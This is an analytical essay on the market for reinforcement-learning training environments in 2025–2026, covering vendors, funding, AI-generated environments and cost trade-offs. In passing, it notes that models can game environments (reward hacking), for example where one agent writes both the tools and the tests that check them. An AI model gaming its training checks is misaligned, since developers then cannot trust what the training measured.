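Some indirect evidence comes from Chinese developers. The analysts Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, an American data company, sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments greatly improved the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, buying environments helped developers with less compute than the American leaders. But Kourabi and Patel do not compare the models with versions trained without the purchased environments.

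### Greenblatt's sceptical case

Greenblatt argued that better training environments had probably driven a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. In Greenblatt's view, the existing trend already included their effect, and companies would need further improvements just to keep progress at the same pace. This was a response to people who expected a sudden jump in capabilities. They argued that companies had increased RL compute but had trained on poor environments, so progress would accelerate once good ones arrived.

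One reply is that companies had only recently begun to work seriously on environments, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the extra effort would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Progress would exceed the trend only if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence that they were. Calling environments a bottleneck essentially means claiming that they are a much better use of resources, so Greenblatt's argument counts against the stronger claims about scarcity.

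Greenblatt still expected the quality of environments to matter a great deal, though probably not more than anything else, and thought it could be reasonable for a company to spend 5% of its budget on them. A billion dollars would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

A steady trend also can't show whether compute or environments are scarcer. If progress each year requires both more compute and better environments, the trend can stay smooth whichever is harder to obtain. Greenblatt and Mechanize could both be right if environments were the main constraint but companies eased it gradually.

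Anthropic's later progress is some evidence against Greenblatt's forecast. The speedup that nostalgebraist attributed to large-scale RL came in late 2025, soon after Greenblatt's post, when Anthropic was a particularly active buyer of environments. But RL on that scale also takes more compute, and other changes at the company may have contributed.

### The environment industry in late 2026

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were young, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. By autumn, some had grown quickly. Halluminate, which has nine employees, builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that its customers include four of the top five American developers of closed models, that its annual revenue is in the middle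 of the eight-figure range, and that it is profitable. If its revenue is about $50 million, that is more than $5 million per employee, though Halluminate also relies on a network of outside experts.

High revenue from so few people suggests that developers had few good alternatives, as one would expect in a shortage. But one successful company is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the figures come from Halluminate itself.

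Wu also estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months, or grow by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year, for them to remain useful to leading models. A more complex environment might have longer tasks, harder reasoning or more files. One of the company's tests has 88 tasks. In one of them, an agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the 88 tasks. Environments that were adequate in 2025 may have lost much of their value by late 2026, so a large stock of old tasks doesn't mean the shortage is over.

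Money was also going to other suppliers. Scale AI, a large data company, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments. In July, Mercor, which supplies expert contractors to AI developers, agreed to buy the environment builder Deeptune (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026), which had raised $43 million four months earlier. The same month, Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in funding, partly from individuals who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, writes that the company is betting on better training grounds, not bigger models.

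Some of the new money is going towards greater variety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. In October, the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on data from businesses to build similar environments. This one supplier plans to spend as much as Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending a year earlier.

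The venture investor Brian Zhan told a machine-learning conference in 2026 that leading developers were budgeting billions for environments (Zhan, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*). Even if he is right, this doesn't show that environments have become more important relative to compute. OpenAI plans to double its spending on training between 2026 and 2027, so spending on environments could also double without its share changing.

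### Environments built by AI

If AI can build good environments cheaply, the shortage may be temporary. For code, much of the work is already automatic. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories. A program kept changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project. The program ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept the task only if at least one test failed before, all the failed tests passed afterwards, and nothing else broke.

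This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes, so even the huge supply of public code contains a limited number of ready-made tasks. Other methods create more by inserting bugs into working software. Kourabi and Patel also believe that companies were buying failed start-ups just to get their private code. Experiments by He and colleagues found that adding new worlds helped more than adding tasks, and a private repository adds a new world, whereas another inserted bug adds only a task.

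Barnett and colleagues proposed another source of training tasks, which they call replication training. A model receives a detailed description of an existing program and has to write a program that behaves identically. Its work can be checked against the original, so any software could in principle become a task. They acknowledged that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly.

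Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that AI might need about three more years before it could build high-quality environments mostly by itself. AI agents built the environments for *Agent-World* in early 2026, which is partial evidence that this estimate was too long, depending on what counts as high quality. The pipeline kept a tool if its code compiled and passed more than half of its tests, but the same coding agent wrote both the tool and the tests. A commercial buyer worried about reward hacking would probably want stricter checks.

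A language model can also act as a world model and invent the environment's responses, which saves the work of writing the underlying software. If an agent asked to book a flight, for example, the language model would make up a plausible confirmation. The *Agent-World* paper warns that such simulators hallucinate and often depart from how real systems behave. The simulator might confirm a seat on a flight that it had earlier described as full, and the agent would then be trained on that error.

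He and colleagues also tested DreamGym, which uses a language model to simulate an environment's responses. Each DreamGym environment was worth 0.59 of a real one, compared with 0.71 for environments written as code. Performance fell below that of real data alone when the ratio of simulated to real reached about six to one, compared with nine to one for the coded environments. Simulated environments were therefore a useful supplement but depended on a supply of real ones.

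A large number of training exercises doesn't guarantee variety. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training*, by a developer of practice environments for cloud computing, argues that ten million similar exercises just repeat the same lesson. Exercises with a single broken component can also leave an agent unprepared for real systems, where many services depend on one another and fail in different ways.

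Zhan doubts that human-made environments will be the lasting solution, because a model can always find ways to game them. He favours feedback from the physical world, such as laboratory experiments on new materials or robots at work. This feedback is hard to game, but collecting it takes time and equipment, so it may be difficult to expand quickly.

### Market prices and the $40 threshold

Market prices are far above the threshold of about $40 at which He and colleagues no longer rank new worlds first. A $20,000 copy of a website costs 500 times the threshold, and a $300,000 copy of Slack costs 7,500 times the threshold. Taken literally, the threshold implies that developers should almost never buy either.

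But the threshold comes from very small training runs. The largest used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, after correcting the apparent error in the stated base compute. If 10¹⁸ FLOP cost $2, that run would cost about $8,000, less than the price of one website copy. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $200 million at the same rate. An environment that saved 1% of the compute would be worth $80 for the smaller run and $2 million for the larger one.

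Reuse also lowers the effective price. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models. A $20,000 copy with 200 tasks, used to train five models, costs $20 per task per model.

Diminishing returns work in the opposite direction. With He and colleagues' exponent of 0.44 for worlds, the benefit of adding one more is proportional to W^(−1.44), where W is the number a developer already has. Going from 10 worlds to 1,000 would therefore reduce the benefit of the next one by a factor of

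100^1.44 ≈ 760.

A new world could be worth more to a large developer, because it has much more to gain from each improvement in its models, or less, because it probably already owns many more worlds. The experiments covered too few repositories to show which effect is larger, and He et al. advise developers to repeat the calculation with their own costs. OpenAI's purchase of hundreds of website copies suggests that the company valued a new world at far more than $40.
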